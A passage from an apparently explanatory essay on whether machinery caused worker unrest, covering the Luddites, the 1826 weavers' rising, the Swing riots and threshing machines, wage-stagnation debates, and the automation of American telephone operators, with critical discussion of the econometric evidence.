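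Yet the same machine could cause riots in one county and very few in another. The scribbling engine, which prepared wool for spinning, met some opposition in Yorkshire in the 1780s, but workers there soon accepted it. Scribbling was only one of several jobs that journeymen did in a Yorkshire clothier's workshop. In Wiltshire and Somerset it was the whole occupation of specialist workmen, who resisted the engine fiercely from 1791. Griffin's comparison suggests that resistance depended on how much of a person's livelihood the machine took away, but it can't isolate that cause because the two regions differed in other ways too.

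### Lancashire: food riots and power looms

Machine breaking in Lancashire and Cheshire is difficult to separate from anger about food. On 13 April 1812 a crowd rioted over food in Macclesfield. It included spinners from Stockport, and carters and coal miners from the surrounding villages. The next day the same group attacked a steam-powered factory at Edgeley, near Stockport, and eventually broke its looms. A week later a crowd attacked a power-loom mill at Middleton, where the defenders shot several people dead. On 24 April another crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton.

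The power loom did not threaten coal miners, but Griffin describes Lancashire Luddism as the response of whole communities, in which neighbours and relatives joined in whatever their trade. The power loom had not yet displaced many weavers either. Edward Baines, a journalist who published a history of the cotton industry in 1835, put the number of power looms in Britain at 2,400 in 1813. There were then some 200,000 handloom weavers. The weavers among the rioters may well have acted on what they expected the looms to do, but so few machines cannot have caused losses on the scale of 1812.

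### War, bread and the repeal of old laws

Three regions with different machines had riots within about a year of each other, which suggests a shared cause. The most obvious is the collapse of trade during the war with France. Napoleon closed much of Europe to British goods from 1806. Britain responded with the Orders in Council, which restricted the trade of neutral countries, and the United States retaliated by refusing British imports in 1811. British exports to America fell by about four-fifths between 1810 and 1811. Demand fell for stockings, woollens and cottons, and employers cut pay and laid people off.

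High food prices help to explain some of the riots, but they explain little about the first frame breaking, at Arnold in March 1811. Wheat averaged about 106 shillings a quarter (roughly 220 kilograms) in 1810 and 95 shillings in 1811, so it became cheaper in the year that frame breaking began. In 1812 it averaged 126 shillings, and expensive bread helps to explain why Lancashire crowds attacked food dealers that spring.

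Parliament had also repealed old legal protections in the woollen trade in 1809, including limits on hiring people without an apprenticeship and a sixteenth-century ban on gig mills. Griffin calls the repeal pivotal. The croppers had spent money for years on petitions and lawyers to get the old laws enforced, and the repeal made that impossible.

These laws did not apply to cotton or stockings, so the repeal cannot directly explain the riots in Lancashire or Nottinghamshire. But Parliament had also turned away workers in those trades, rejecting the knitters' bill on wages and apprentices in the 1770s and the cotton weavers' requests for a minimum wage in 1808. Soldiers shot two weavers dead at a mass meeting in Manchester, according to Griffin, and a strike then won a 20 per cent pay rise that disappeared when trade slackened in late 1810. Thompson saw Luddism as the crisis point of this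 wider change, in which the state stopped protecting working people and left them to the market.

If Thompson was right, the croppers do not fit Ogburn's theory well. They rebelled after the repeal of 1809, which counts as an adjustment by Ogburn's definition because it brought the law into line with new machinery.

### Bargaining by riot

The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in *The machine breakers* (1952) that much of the destruction was "collective bargaining by riot". This changed how historians thought about machine breakers, whom many had regarded as desperate people lashing out at progress they did not understand. Workers damaged whatever would cost an employer most, whether that was a machine, wool, finished cloth or a haystack. In the 1740s, miners in the Northumberland coalfield burned pithead machinery they had nothing against, won a sizeable pay rise and went back to using the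 machinery.

Sabotage had practical advantages over a strike. Knitters worked in ones and twos across dozens of villages, had no strike fund, and could not easily stop others from taking their work, but nobody could use a broken frame. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham said that knitters who owned their frames could hurt their employer by stopping work. Where the firm owned the frames and rented them out, he thought breaking them was probably the knitters' most effective form of pressure.

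The law gave workers another reason for secrecy. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to join together to raise pay, punishable by up to three months in jail. An employer could name the leaders of an open strike to a magistrate, while frame breakers came in disguise. But the ban cannot have started machine breaking. Hobsbawm's examples go back to the seventeenth century, and knitters destroyed some 300 frames belonging to one Nottingham employer in the 1770s.

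Hobsbawm accepted that some workers, including the croppers, attacked machines because the machines threatened their jobs, but he thought even these workers cared less about technology than about control of the labour market. The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London rioted against labour-saving looms in 1675, people wearing printed cotton in 1719, cheap immigrant labour in 1736 and pay cuts in the 1760s. In Lancashire between 1778 and 1780, rioters smashed large spinning jennies that only factories could use but spared those with 24 spindles or fewer, which fitted in a cottage.

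Later historians have accepted much of this argument. Griffin agrees that putting pressure on employers was the most common motive in the Midlands in 1811. According to Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, George Rudé adopted the idea of bargaining in his comparative work on crowds, which stressed the survival of traditional values. Hobsbawm's claim that unions hardly existed in these trades has less support. The Nottingham knitters had an association in the 1770s strong enough to influence parliamentary elections, and the Wiltshire shearmen, who did the same work as croppers, combined strikes with arson in 1802.

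Matthew Roberts, whose research Griffin discusses, finds that unions and appeals to the law mattered in Nottingham but were not central in the surrounding villages, where much of the frame breaking happened. The term "bargaining" may therefore overstate how organised the villagers were.

Hobsbawm also went too far in writing that the Midland attacks of 1811–12 were not directed against new machinery at all, given the attack on the wide frames at Bulwell. His phrase also fits the Yorkshire croppers badly. A pay rise would not have settled their dispute, because it would not have helped croppers who had lost their jobs.

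### Troops, hangings and the end of Luddism

The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites. Hobsbawm points out that this was far more than Wellington took to fight the French in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. In Nottingham, officials and hosiers set up a £2,000 fund to reward informers, but few people came forward.

In March 1812 Parliament passed the Frame-Breaking Act, which raised the maximum penalty for destroying a stocking frame from fourteen years' transportation (exile to a penal colony) to death. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. The court at Nottingham sentenced seven people to transportation that spring for offences connected with the riots, according to an old account quoted in History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur*.

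The act covered the knitting and lace trades, so prosecutors elsewhere charged people with other capital crimes. At Lancaster in 1812 the authorities hanged eight people, four for burning the Westhoughton mill and four for offences in food riots. A special court met at York in January 1813, and within a fortnight the authorities had hanged 17 men. Three were hanged for Horsfall's murder and the other 14 for the attack on Rawfolds mill or for robberies, many of which were raids for weapons.

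Griffin attributes the end of organised machine breaking in the cloth trades to repression and to the workers' inability to damage the big mills. The dates make it hard to say how much the punishments contributed. The Nottinghamshire attacks were already fading when the Frame-Breaking Act became law, and the Yorkshire attacks grew in the weeks after it. The York hangings came more than six months after the last large assault on a Yorkshire mill. Armed guards, like those at Rawfolds, probably did more than the hangings to stop such assaults. The government also withdrew the Orders in Council in June 1812, which removed one of the grievances, though war with America began in the same month.

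### The handloom weavers and the riots of 1826

Handloom weavers first prospered because of machines. Spinning machines made cotton yarn cheap and plentiful, so employers needed many more people to weave it. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) collects estimates of the weavers' numbers and weekly pay. Their numbers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850. Their pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to a peak of 276 pence (23 shillings) in 1805, and was back to 75 pence by 1830.

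That is a fall of 73 per cent in 25 years. Wheat became about 30 per cent cheaper over the same period, but a week's pay still bought less than half as much wheat as in 1805. The power loom cannot have caused the whole decline, since pay began to fall when there were hardly any power looms. Weaving was easy to learn, and newcomers kept entering the trade even as it paid less. But Baines counted 14,150 power looms in 1820 and 55,500 in 1829, and by then they were taking work from weavers who already had little money to spare.

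The worst riots came during a slump. The financial crisis described in the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* lasted from late 1825 until August 1827. Unemployment reached 60 per cent in some districts, according to Lancaster Castle's *The Lancashire Riots*. On 24 April 1826 about 1,000 people met on Whinney Hill, near Accrington. One group smashed 60 looms at a nearby mill, and another went to Oswaldtwistle and smashed 154 at two mills. Soldiers they met on the way did not stop them, and some shared their rations with the crowd.

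The army's attitude changed on 26 April, when soldiers fired on a crowd of between 3,000 and 4,000 people who had marched to a mill at Chatterton. They killed at least six, according to the Open University's *Chatterton, April 1826*, or four, according to Lancaster Castle. The rising went on until 3 May and spread into Yorkshire. The National Archives' *The Weavers’ Rising of 1826* puts the damage at more than 1,100 power looms, which made the rising the most serious industrial sabotage since the Luddites.

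The rising of 1826 and the croppers' campaign fit the displacement version of the claim more closely than the other riots do. In 1826 the crowds came from weaving districts and went from mill to mill looking for power looms, which did the weavers' work. Expensive bread is a poor alternative explanation, because wheat cost less than half as much in 1826 as in 1812. But the slump was also necessary, since thousands of power looms had been running for years before anyone marched on Whinney Hill.

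Hobsbawm argued that this delay occurs because employers tend to buy machines in good times, when displaced workers can find other work and few people are angry enough to resist. By the time a slump comes, the machines are in place with their own trained operators, and the hand workers can only attack from outside.

Merchants and woollen manufacturers in Rossendale, the district around Haslingden and Rawtenstall, had also opposed power looms, passing resolutions against them some years before. The courts were milder than in 1812 and 1813. The judge at Lancaster acknowledged the distress in the country as he sentenced 35 men and 7 women to death. The National Library of Scotland, which holds a printed report of the trial, notes that none of them was executed. Ten were transported for life, and most of the rest went to prison.

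Machine breaking did not save the trade, and the weavers appealed to Parliament again. In the mid-1830s the House of Commons rejected proposals to regulate their wages. In 1841 a royal commission advised them to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. By then many had turned to Chartism, a movement that began in 1838 and demanded the vote for all men. Its 1842 petition had more than three million signatures.

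Chartism's strongholds included weaving towns and villages in Lancashire and Yorkshire. Weavers had first petitioned over wages, then broken looms, then campaigned for the vote, which suggests that they turned to a new kind of protest as each one failed. But displacement explains only part of Chartism, because factory workers, miners and shoemakers also joined in large numbers, and power looms had not taken their jobs.

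### Engels' pause

Weavers were an extreme case, but pay rose slowly across much of Britain. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich while workers stayed poor. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) uses Engels's name for the period when output grew but wages barely rose. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (what pay could buy) rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

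Allen explains the change with a model of investment. New technology increased the demand for capital such as machines and buildings, so the annual return on capital rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested part of their profits. Once they had built up enough capital for the new technology, wages began to rise in step with output.

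Other economic historians dispute the figures. Crafts found that Allen's method for output gives 39 per cent when calculated correctly, and that Allen's own price index gives a wage rise of 18 per cent. Two other sets of estimates show much larger gains for workers.

| Growth from 1780 to 1840 | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| Allen's headline figures | 46% | 12% |
| Allen's methods, as recalculated by Crafts | 39% | 18% |
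| Humphries and Weisdorf | – | 35% |
| Clark | – | 46.5% |

The disagreement with Gregory Clark is largely about the cost of living, because the same pay bought more if prices were lower. Allen replied that an index combining the best of Clark's price data with the older data is much closer to the older index, and that wages stopped rising for a time even in Clark's series. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher wage estimates.

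Crafts rejects Allen's conclusion about who gained. Workers spent much of their pay on food and rent, but many of the goods they made, especially cotton cloth, were getting cheaper. Their pay could therefore keep up with the value of what they produced and still buy little more bread. When pay is compared with the value of output, labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44.4 per cent. In Crafts's figures, capital owners gained mainly at the expense of landowners.

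This dispute has limited importance for the history of unrest. Even if Clark is right that the average worker's pay bought nearly 50% more by 1840, croppers and handloom weavers still lost most of what they had.

A pause in wage growth lasting several decades also cannot explain the timing of riots that lasted days or weeks. In the wage series Crafts uses, which smooths out single years, average real earnings rose by less than 5 per cent between 1800 and 1830. Earnings were almost as flat around the quiet years as around the violent ones. The riots coincided with slumps in 1811–12, 1816 and 1826. It is plausible that stagnant wages made those slumps more dangerous by leaving families with no savings, but nobody can test this with national averages.

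The speed of mechanisation does not predict the timing of the riots well either. Baines's estimates imply that Britain added about 4,600 power looms a year between 1820 and 1829, and about 11,000 a year between 1829 and 1833. Weavers' position worsened faster in those later years, but there was no rising on the scale of 1826.

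## Did threshing machines cause the Swing riots of 1830?

Four years after the weavers' rising, farm labourers across southern and eastern England began smashing threshing machines. They also burned barns and haystacks, demanded higher pay and sent threatening letters, many signed by a fictional "Captain Swing", who gave the riots their name. The riots reached more than a thousand parishes (the small districts that ran poor relief), so economists can compare thousands of places with and without the machine.

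### Threshing as winter work

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers did it by hand in a barn, beating the corn with a flail (a wooden staff with a shorter stick swinging from one end). Farmers could leave the job until winter, when there was little other work on a corn farm. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) cites an estimate that threshing provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A landowner from Canterbury described a parish with 23 barns and no machines, where at least 15 men could find threshing work until May.

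Andrew Meikle, a Scottish millwright, invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, and they spread slowly until about 1810. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold. Threshing that took ten men sixteen weeks by hand would take them just over three weeks with a horse-driven machine. Farmers could also manage without the men, because women and boys could work the machine.

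Threshing machines took away work in winter, when labourers had the least chance of replacing it. In the parishes that answered a government inquiry of 1834, unemployment averaged 12.8 per cent in winter and 6.7 per cent in summer. Caprettini and Voth report winter unemployment of 7.6 per cent where machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. Both figures are well below the winter average in their own data, so they probably measure the rise in unemployment from summer to winter. Summer unemployment hardly differed between the two groups, as expected if the machines caused the winter difference.

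Labourers had many other troubles. Farmers had largely stopped hiring by the year and took men on by the week or the day. Soldiers had come home after 1815 looking for work, parishes had cut poor relief, and the harvest of 1829 had failed.

### The course of the riots

*Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) dates the start of the riots to 3 August 1830, when there were three disturbances at Sevenoaks in Kent. Machine breaking began in east Kent on 28 August, and gangs of twenty to fifty had smashed about a hundred machines there by the end of October, according to The Peel Web's *Rural Unrest in the 1830s*. *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?* (Griffin, 2009) describes an earlier wave of attacks on machines by labourers in Essex, early in 1829, which stayed local.

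The riots spread across the southern counties and into East Anglia and the Midlands in November 1830, peaked late that month, and had largely ended by February. Caprettini and Voth count more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

Besides an end to the machines, labourers wanted higher wages, more work and better poor relief. They also called for lower rents and tithes (payments to the church), which many farmers wanted too. Griffin notes that crowds in much of east Sussex, Surrey and north-west Kent demonstrated over wages and relief but broke hardly any machines. The Peel Web values the damage from arson at £100,000 and the damage to farm machinery at only £8,000, although some of the fires may have been revenge on farmers who used machines.

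The courts held 1,976 trials and passed 252 death sentences. According to the Peel Web, the authorities carried out 19 of these and commuted the other 233 to transportation for life. They transported 505 people in all and jailed 644. Another 800 were acquitted or bound over to keep the peace.

### Comparing parishes with and without machines

Some economic historians doubt that machinery mattered much. Joel Mokyr and two colleagues thought that accounts of the Luddite and Swing riots had "greatly exaggerated" workers' fear of being replaced. Caprettini and Voth (2018) quote this view in *Rage against the machines*, an earlier summary of their research. They reply that Swing rioters often asked farmers to destroy their own threshing machines, and broke the machines only when the farmers refused.

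Nobody counted threshing machines at the time, so Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm for sale or rent with its machine, and others came from manufacturers who listed their customers. Caprettini and Voth also included machines mentioned in the *General Views of Agriculture*, a series of official surveys. Of the 9,674 parishes in their data, about 5 per cent had at least one recorded machine.

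They then matched the machines to a list of riots that local historians had compiled from court records and newspapers. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with one.

Part of this gap could arise because nobody can break a threshing machine in a parish that has none. But riots without attacks on machinery were also nearly twice as common in parishes with an advertised machine. The 2018 summary reports attacks on farm machinery in 3 per cent of parishes without an advertised machine and 6.4 per cent of those with one. Subtracting these from the rounded totals of 14 and 26 per cent leaves 11 and about 20 per cent of parishes that rioted without attacking machinery.

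Newspapers are another possible source of error, because a district with a good newspaper might have more advertisements and more reports of riots. Caprettini and Voth allowed for each parish's distance from the nearest newspaper town, as well as its population density, share of people working in agriculture, ratio of men to women, and distance from Elham, the Kent village where they place the first riots. After these adjustments, each recorded machine was associated with 0.39 extra riots, or 0.35 when they compared parishes only within the same broad region. All of these factors together account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in riots between parishes.

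### Clay soil as a test of cause

A simple comparison of parishes with and without threshing machines can't establish whether the machines caused riots. Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine, which would hide part of the machines' effect. The Victorian writer James Caird met an Oxfordshire farmer who had his land dug with spades instead of ploughed because he had so many men to employ. Some unknown feature of a parish could also have encouraged both machines and riots.

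Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable, like the hard water in the herring village example. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit. Most English clay was wet and difficult to work, so farmers tended to sow wheat on lighter land. Parishes with heavy clay soil should therefore have had fewer machines, for a reason unrelated to the labourers' mood.

The records fit this expectation. After adjustment for the other characteristics, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, the effect of one machine is

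0.218 ÷ 0.034 = 6.4 riots

Comparing parishes within regions gives 6.6.

Caprettini and Voth checked their method by testing whether soil was linked to unrest before 1830. They searched newspapers back to 1750 and found 610 cases of arson and 69 attacks on machines. These earlier incidents were about as common on heavy soil as on light soil, and a difference appeared only in 1830. Heavy and light parishes also had similar population density, occupations and spending on the poor.

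The check is reassuring but not very sensitive. Parishes averaged only 0.067 incidents in over seventy years, compared with 0.308 in the Swing riots, and it is hard to detect a pattern in so few events. Many of the machines were already in use in the 1820s, but unrest was still no more common on light soil. As with the power looms before 1826, having the machines was evidently not enough to start a riot. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a forest fire, saying that somebody will always throw a match and the question is why the forest was dry.

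In an earlier version of the study, Caprettini and Voth used different instruments, combining modern estimates of how well wheat grows in each parish with a measure of river flow, because fast water could drive a threshing machine. Both measures predicted where there were machines and where there were riots. The result is therefore less likely to depend on a peculiarity of clay, although rivers could have affected local life in other ways, such as by powering mills.

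### How many riots did the machines cause?

Multiplying the effect of one machine by the average number of machines per parish (0.062) gives the number of riots per parish that machines would have caused. The actual average was 0.308 riots per parish.

| Method | Extra riots per recorded machine | Riots per parish due to machines | Share of all riots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression, within regions | 0.35 | 0.022 | 7% |
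| Simple regression | 0.39 | 0.024 | 8% |
| Soil instrument | 6.4 | 0.397 | 129% |
| Soil instrument, within regions | 6.6 | 0.409 | 133% |

The soil estimates can't be right for every machine, because they imply that the average parish would have had fewer than zero riots without machines. The simple estimates are possible but about seventeen times smaller, so whether the machines were a minor cause of the riots or the main one depends on the method used.

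Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the difference to machines missing from their data. They know of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. Many parishes counted as having no machine must therefore have had at least one. This makes the parishes with and without recorded machines more alike, which lowers the simple estimates.

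Machines missing from the records can also explain why the soil estimate is so large for a single machine, but not why the total it implies is impossible. Suppose the records included one machine in nine everywhere. Each real machine would then have caused 6.4 ÷ 9, or about 0.7 riots, which is easy to believe. But there would also be nine times as many machines, or 0.56 per parish, so the total would still be about 0.4 riots per parish (0.7 × 0.56).

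Chance could account for some of the excess. The margin of error on the 6.4 runs from about 3.2 to 9.5, and any value below 5 would mean machines caused no more riots than actually occurred. At 3.2, they would have caused roughly two-thirds of the riots. The estimate also reflects only parishes where whether farmers bought a machine depended on the soil, and labourers there may have been more likely to riot than labourers elsewhere.

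The other possibility is that soil affected riots through something other than machines. Parishes with light soil grew more wheat, so more of their labourers depended on threshing in winter. When the harvest failed in 1829, there was less grain to thresh, and these labourers would have lost work even where no farmer owned a machine. The check on earlier unrest would not detect this effect, because it would appear only after a very bad harvest. Caprettini and Voth adjusted for how suitable the land was for cereals in general, but not for how much wheat each parish grew.

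Even a small effect of this kind would change the estimate substantially, because the method divides by only 0.034. If heavy soil prevented 0.1 riots per parish for reasons unrelated to machines, the estimate would fall from 6.4 to (0.218 − 0.1) ÷ 0.034, or about 3.5.

The study is therefore much stronger evidence that threshing machines made riots more likely than of how many riots they caused. The raw figures, the adjusted figures and the estimates from both sets of instruments all link the machines to more riots. The study provides little evidence about whether the pace of change mattered. Caprettini and Voth describe the loss of threshing work as rapid, but they counted the machines in each parish over three decades and did not compare sudden arrivals with gradual ones.

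### Towns and common land

The link between machines and riots was weaker near industry. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, each machine was associated with about a third as many extra riots as in the farther half. They explain this with Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, arguing that labourers who could walk to a town with jobs went there instead of rioting.

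The idea that labourers near growing towns were calmer because some could leave is an inference, since the study did not track anyone who moved. Farmers near these towns also had to compete with urban employers for workers, so they may have paid more even before threshing machines arrived. Those higher wages could have kept labourers calmer even if nobody left.

The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, turning shared pasture into private fields. Labourers had often kept a cow or a few sheep on the commons. Without that pasture they relied almost entirely on wages, so losing a winter's threshing work would have hurt them much more. However, Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, found that enclosed parishes in their data did not have more riots overall, but that riots spread into them more easily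 from neighbouring parishes.

Caprettini and Voth acknowledge that both of their comparisons are only suggestive. Within each half of the data, soil predicts machines too weakly to serve as an instrument, so they had to use simple regression instead. The enclosure figures also describe whole districts rather than single parishes.

### How the riots spread

Riots could break out in a parish with no threshing machines because people in the next village had rioted the week before. *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Aidt, Leon-Ablan and Satchell, 2021) traced this spread week by week, using data on 2,818 riots in 10,335 parishes over 40 weeks. Poverty, soil and the number of machines in a parish barely changed in that time, so if riots became more likely just after a riot nearby, imitation is a better explanation than shared hardship.

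They found that one riot within 10 kilometres raised the expected number of riots in a parish by 0.0029 in the following week, which is more than half the average of 0.0054 per parish per week. A typical parish had 34 neighbours within that distance, so one riot led to about 0.1 more in the surrounding area a week later. At the height of the unrest, each riot led to about 1.7 more, which is why the number of riots rose so quickly in November.

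News of the riots seems to have travelled by word of mouth. In the week after a country fair, riots became more common nearby, but mainly if there had already been riots close to the fair. Being near a coach stop or a town with a newspaper made no difference. Most farm labourers could not read, and 10 kilometres was about as far as they usually walked.

Arrests reduced rioting in a parish the next week, but not in neighbouring parishes. Lenient sentencing may have encouraged further attacks. The first machine breakers tried in Kent got four days in prison, when the maximum was seven years' transportation, and attacks spread quickly afterwards.

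Organisers also mattered. Nobody kept a list of village activists, so Aidt and colleagues used petitions to Parliament about slavery, Catholic rights and electoral reform as a sign of where such people lived. Riots spread more readily into parishes that had sent petitions. In their companion study, Aidt and Leon-Ablan found that these parishes were no more likely than others to riot when there were no riots nearby. Local leaders apparently helped labourers join the riots but did not start them.

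Imitation complicates the evidence on machines. Aidt and Leon-Ablan estimated that each riot with a local cause led to about 3.15 more elsewhere, so a machine that provoked one riot could have indirectly caused several others in parishes that had no machine. A comparison of parishes with and without machines would miss these indirect effects. Imitation also means that many rioters may have had no grievance against a machine. It doesn't make the soil estimate plausible, though, because that estimate implies more riots than actually happened.

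### The Reform Act of 1832

The riots coincided with a campaign to change how Britain elected Parliament. At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, and Liverpool was the only big new industrial city outside London with its own members of Parliament. The Whigs, who came to power in November 1830 at the height of the riots, wanted to give the others seats and let more property owners vote. The Tories opposed these changes. On 22 March 1831 the reform bill passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, called an election to get a safer majority.

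Aidt and Franck asked whether the riots helped the Whigs win the 1831 election. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the Whigs' share of seats there in 1831 with their earlier results. Each additional riot was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the Whigs' share. The riots had no such association with the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots, so the rioters had not simply lived in areas that already favoured the Whigs.

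The Whig share, including a handful of Radicals, rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck write that the riots explain about half of this increase, but their figures imply about a third. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at an estimated 0.47 points per riot, they account for about 4.5 of the 13.7 points. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large, enough to account for most or all of the increase.

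They attribute the result to fear. Voters and the landowners who controlled many seats had seen violence close by, a few months after a revolution in France, and may have decided that a limited reform was safer than none. The labourers had not asked for this reform, and they could not vote before or after the act, which expanded the electorate to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population. The University of Warwick's *Captain Swing* describes the new government as tougher on the rioters than the Tories had been, with public support that it owed partly to its promise of reform.

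Reform could have failed at several points besides the election. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied the vote of March 1831 and found that violence in towns had some influence on members of Parliament, but violence in the countryside did not. They found clearer effects from peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform. The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn, and it became law in June 1832 only after more unrest, mostly in the industrial Midlands and North. The Swing riots probably made reform easier to pass, but threshing machines contributed much less, because they caused only some of the riots, and the riots produced only some of the Whig gains.

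### Machines and patents after the riots

Machine breaking almost stopped after the trials, but other protest continued. Griffin found far more arson in south-eastern England in 1831 than earlier historians had counted, and more than in any year before the Swing riots. He found only one threshing machine destroyed there in 1832 and 1833. The punishments may have pushed labourers towards arson, which they could commit alone and at night. There may also have been fewer machines left to attack.

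Caprettini and Voth's early work supports the second explanation. According to their 2018 summary, after the riots, farmers in affected places avoided installing new machines, including machines other than threshers. Inventors also took out more patents in parishes farther from the violence, a pattern that did not exist before 1830. A discussion-paper version, *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that the slowdown in adoption and patenting lasted for decades.

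If this is correct, the rioters gained time, which the Luddites and the weavers of 1826 mostly failed to do. But the finding does not appear in the article published in 2020, and the patent evidence has an obvious weakness. Parishes far from the riots were often in the north of England, where industry was growing fastest after 1830, so inventors there might have patented more even if the southern labourers had never attacked a machine.

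## Why have many displaced workers not rioted?

Histories of machine breaking record the croppers, handloom weavers and threshers who broke machines. Workers who lost a trade and quietly took another job, moved away or retired left few traces in court records. A history that starts from riots therefore omits the machines that displaced people without provoking a riot, and makes violence look like the usual response. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021) raise this selection problem in *More Power to the People*, asking how representative anti-machine protests were of workers' responses in general.

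American farming is probably the largest omission. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019) report in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* that about 16 per cent of Americans lived in urban areas in 1861, and nearly 40 per cent by 1900. They attribute the move as much to farm machinery as to new factory jobs, but find little sign that it caused unemployment. In the summer of 1878, during a long depression, farm labourers in parts of the Midwest did burn reapers and other harvesting machines, but the attacks soon stopped.

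Displaced workers who don't riot may still suffer, and their losses can appear in other records, such as crime records. Vickers and Ziebarth argued that mechanisation during the Industrial Revolution raised the share of older men among criminals.

### Telephone operators in the United States

The automation of American telephone exchanges is an unusually clear case because the machines did one job and arrived in each city on a known date. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used this case to study what happens to displaced workers and to the people who would have taken those jobs later.

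Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about 135,000 people did this work in the telephone industry, most of them young, white, American-born women. Operators made up around half the workforce of AT&T, the country's dominant telephone company and soon its largest employer. Turning the dial on a dial telephone sent electrical pulses that set switches at the exchange, so local calls needed no operator. AT&T's engineers expected the equipment to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 per cent.

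The change to dial service was sudden in each city but slow across the country. Engineers prepared an exchange for two or three years and then switched it over in a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Dial service reached 32 per cent of the telephones in AT&T's network by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The last ones got it in 1978.

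Feigenbaum and Gross dated the changeovers from company archives and local newspapers. They used census records to compare 261 cities that changed over by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not, all with populations of 100,000 or less in 1920. Following individual women was harder, because most changed their surnames when they married. The researchers used family trees compiled by genealogists to find about 27,000 operators ten years later and compare them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

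After a changeover, the number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 per cent. The total number of operators nationwide fell by only 16 per cent, from 182,000 in 1930 to 153,000 in 1940, because the network was growing and operators still handled long-distance calls. But the number who were young, white, American-born women fell by 61 per cent, from about 108,000 to 42,000.

Many operators would have left within ten years anyway. The changeover reduced their chance of still being operators in the telephone industry by about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third. Women over 25 lost the most, and were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. Among operators of all ages who still worked, about one in ten had a lower-paying occupation because of the changeover. Some also moved elsewhere, which Hirschman would have called exit.

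A 1933 government survey covered 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found work in other industries, and 27 had done neither. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after the changeover did better. Operators' share of young women's jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points, but the share in restaurant work grew by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.5. The share of young women with a job hardly changed. The margin of error for that estimate is about 0.8 points either way, slightly more than the share of all young women who would have been operators, so a small loss of employment can't be ruled out.

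Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become available. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. But this depended on the state of the economy. In the cities that suffered most at the start of the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after a changeover.

The study measured jobs rather than protest, so it can't show that operators stayed calm. But there is no well-known riot or wave of sabotage against dial exchanges, even though operators knew how to organise. In April 1919 a strike by operators in New England stopped most of the region's telephone service for several days and won a pay rise. Another strike there failed in 1923. Feigenbaum and Gross note that company unions replaced the operators' independent unions in the early 1920s, so the apparent lack of unrest may partly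 reflect the operators' weakness.

High turnover is another likely reason. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year. At that rate, if a company stopped replacing them, a staff of 100 would shrink to 60 after one year, 36 after two and 22 after three. AT&T could, in principle, have removed most jobs during the two or three years of preparation without dismissing anybody, as long as it hired temporary staff to run the switchboards until the changeover. In practice, older women were less likely to leave, and they bore most of the losses. Most operators were in their teens or early twenties and did not expect to stay, whereas a cropper in 1812 had trained for years in a trade that he expected to practise for life.

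Telephone operators did not riot, even though few machines have removed so many jobs from a city in a single day. The slow pace of automation across the country may have mattered more than the speed of change within each city, because it limited how many women were looking for work at once. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross ask why AT&T took nearly a century to automate fully. In a later study, they found that AT&T adopted the machines mainly because the network was growing more complex, so the timing had little to do with keeping workers quiet.

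### Swedish strikes after electrification

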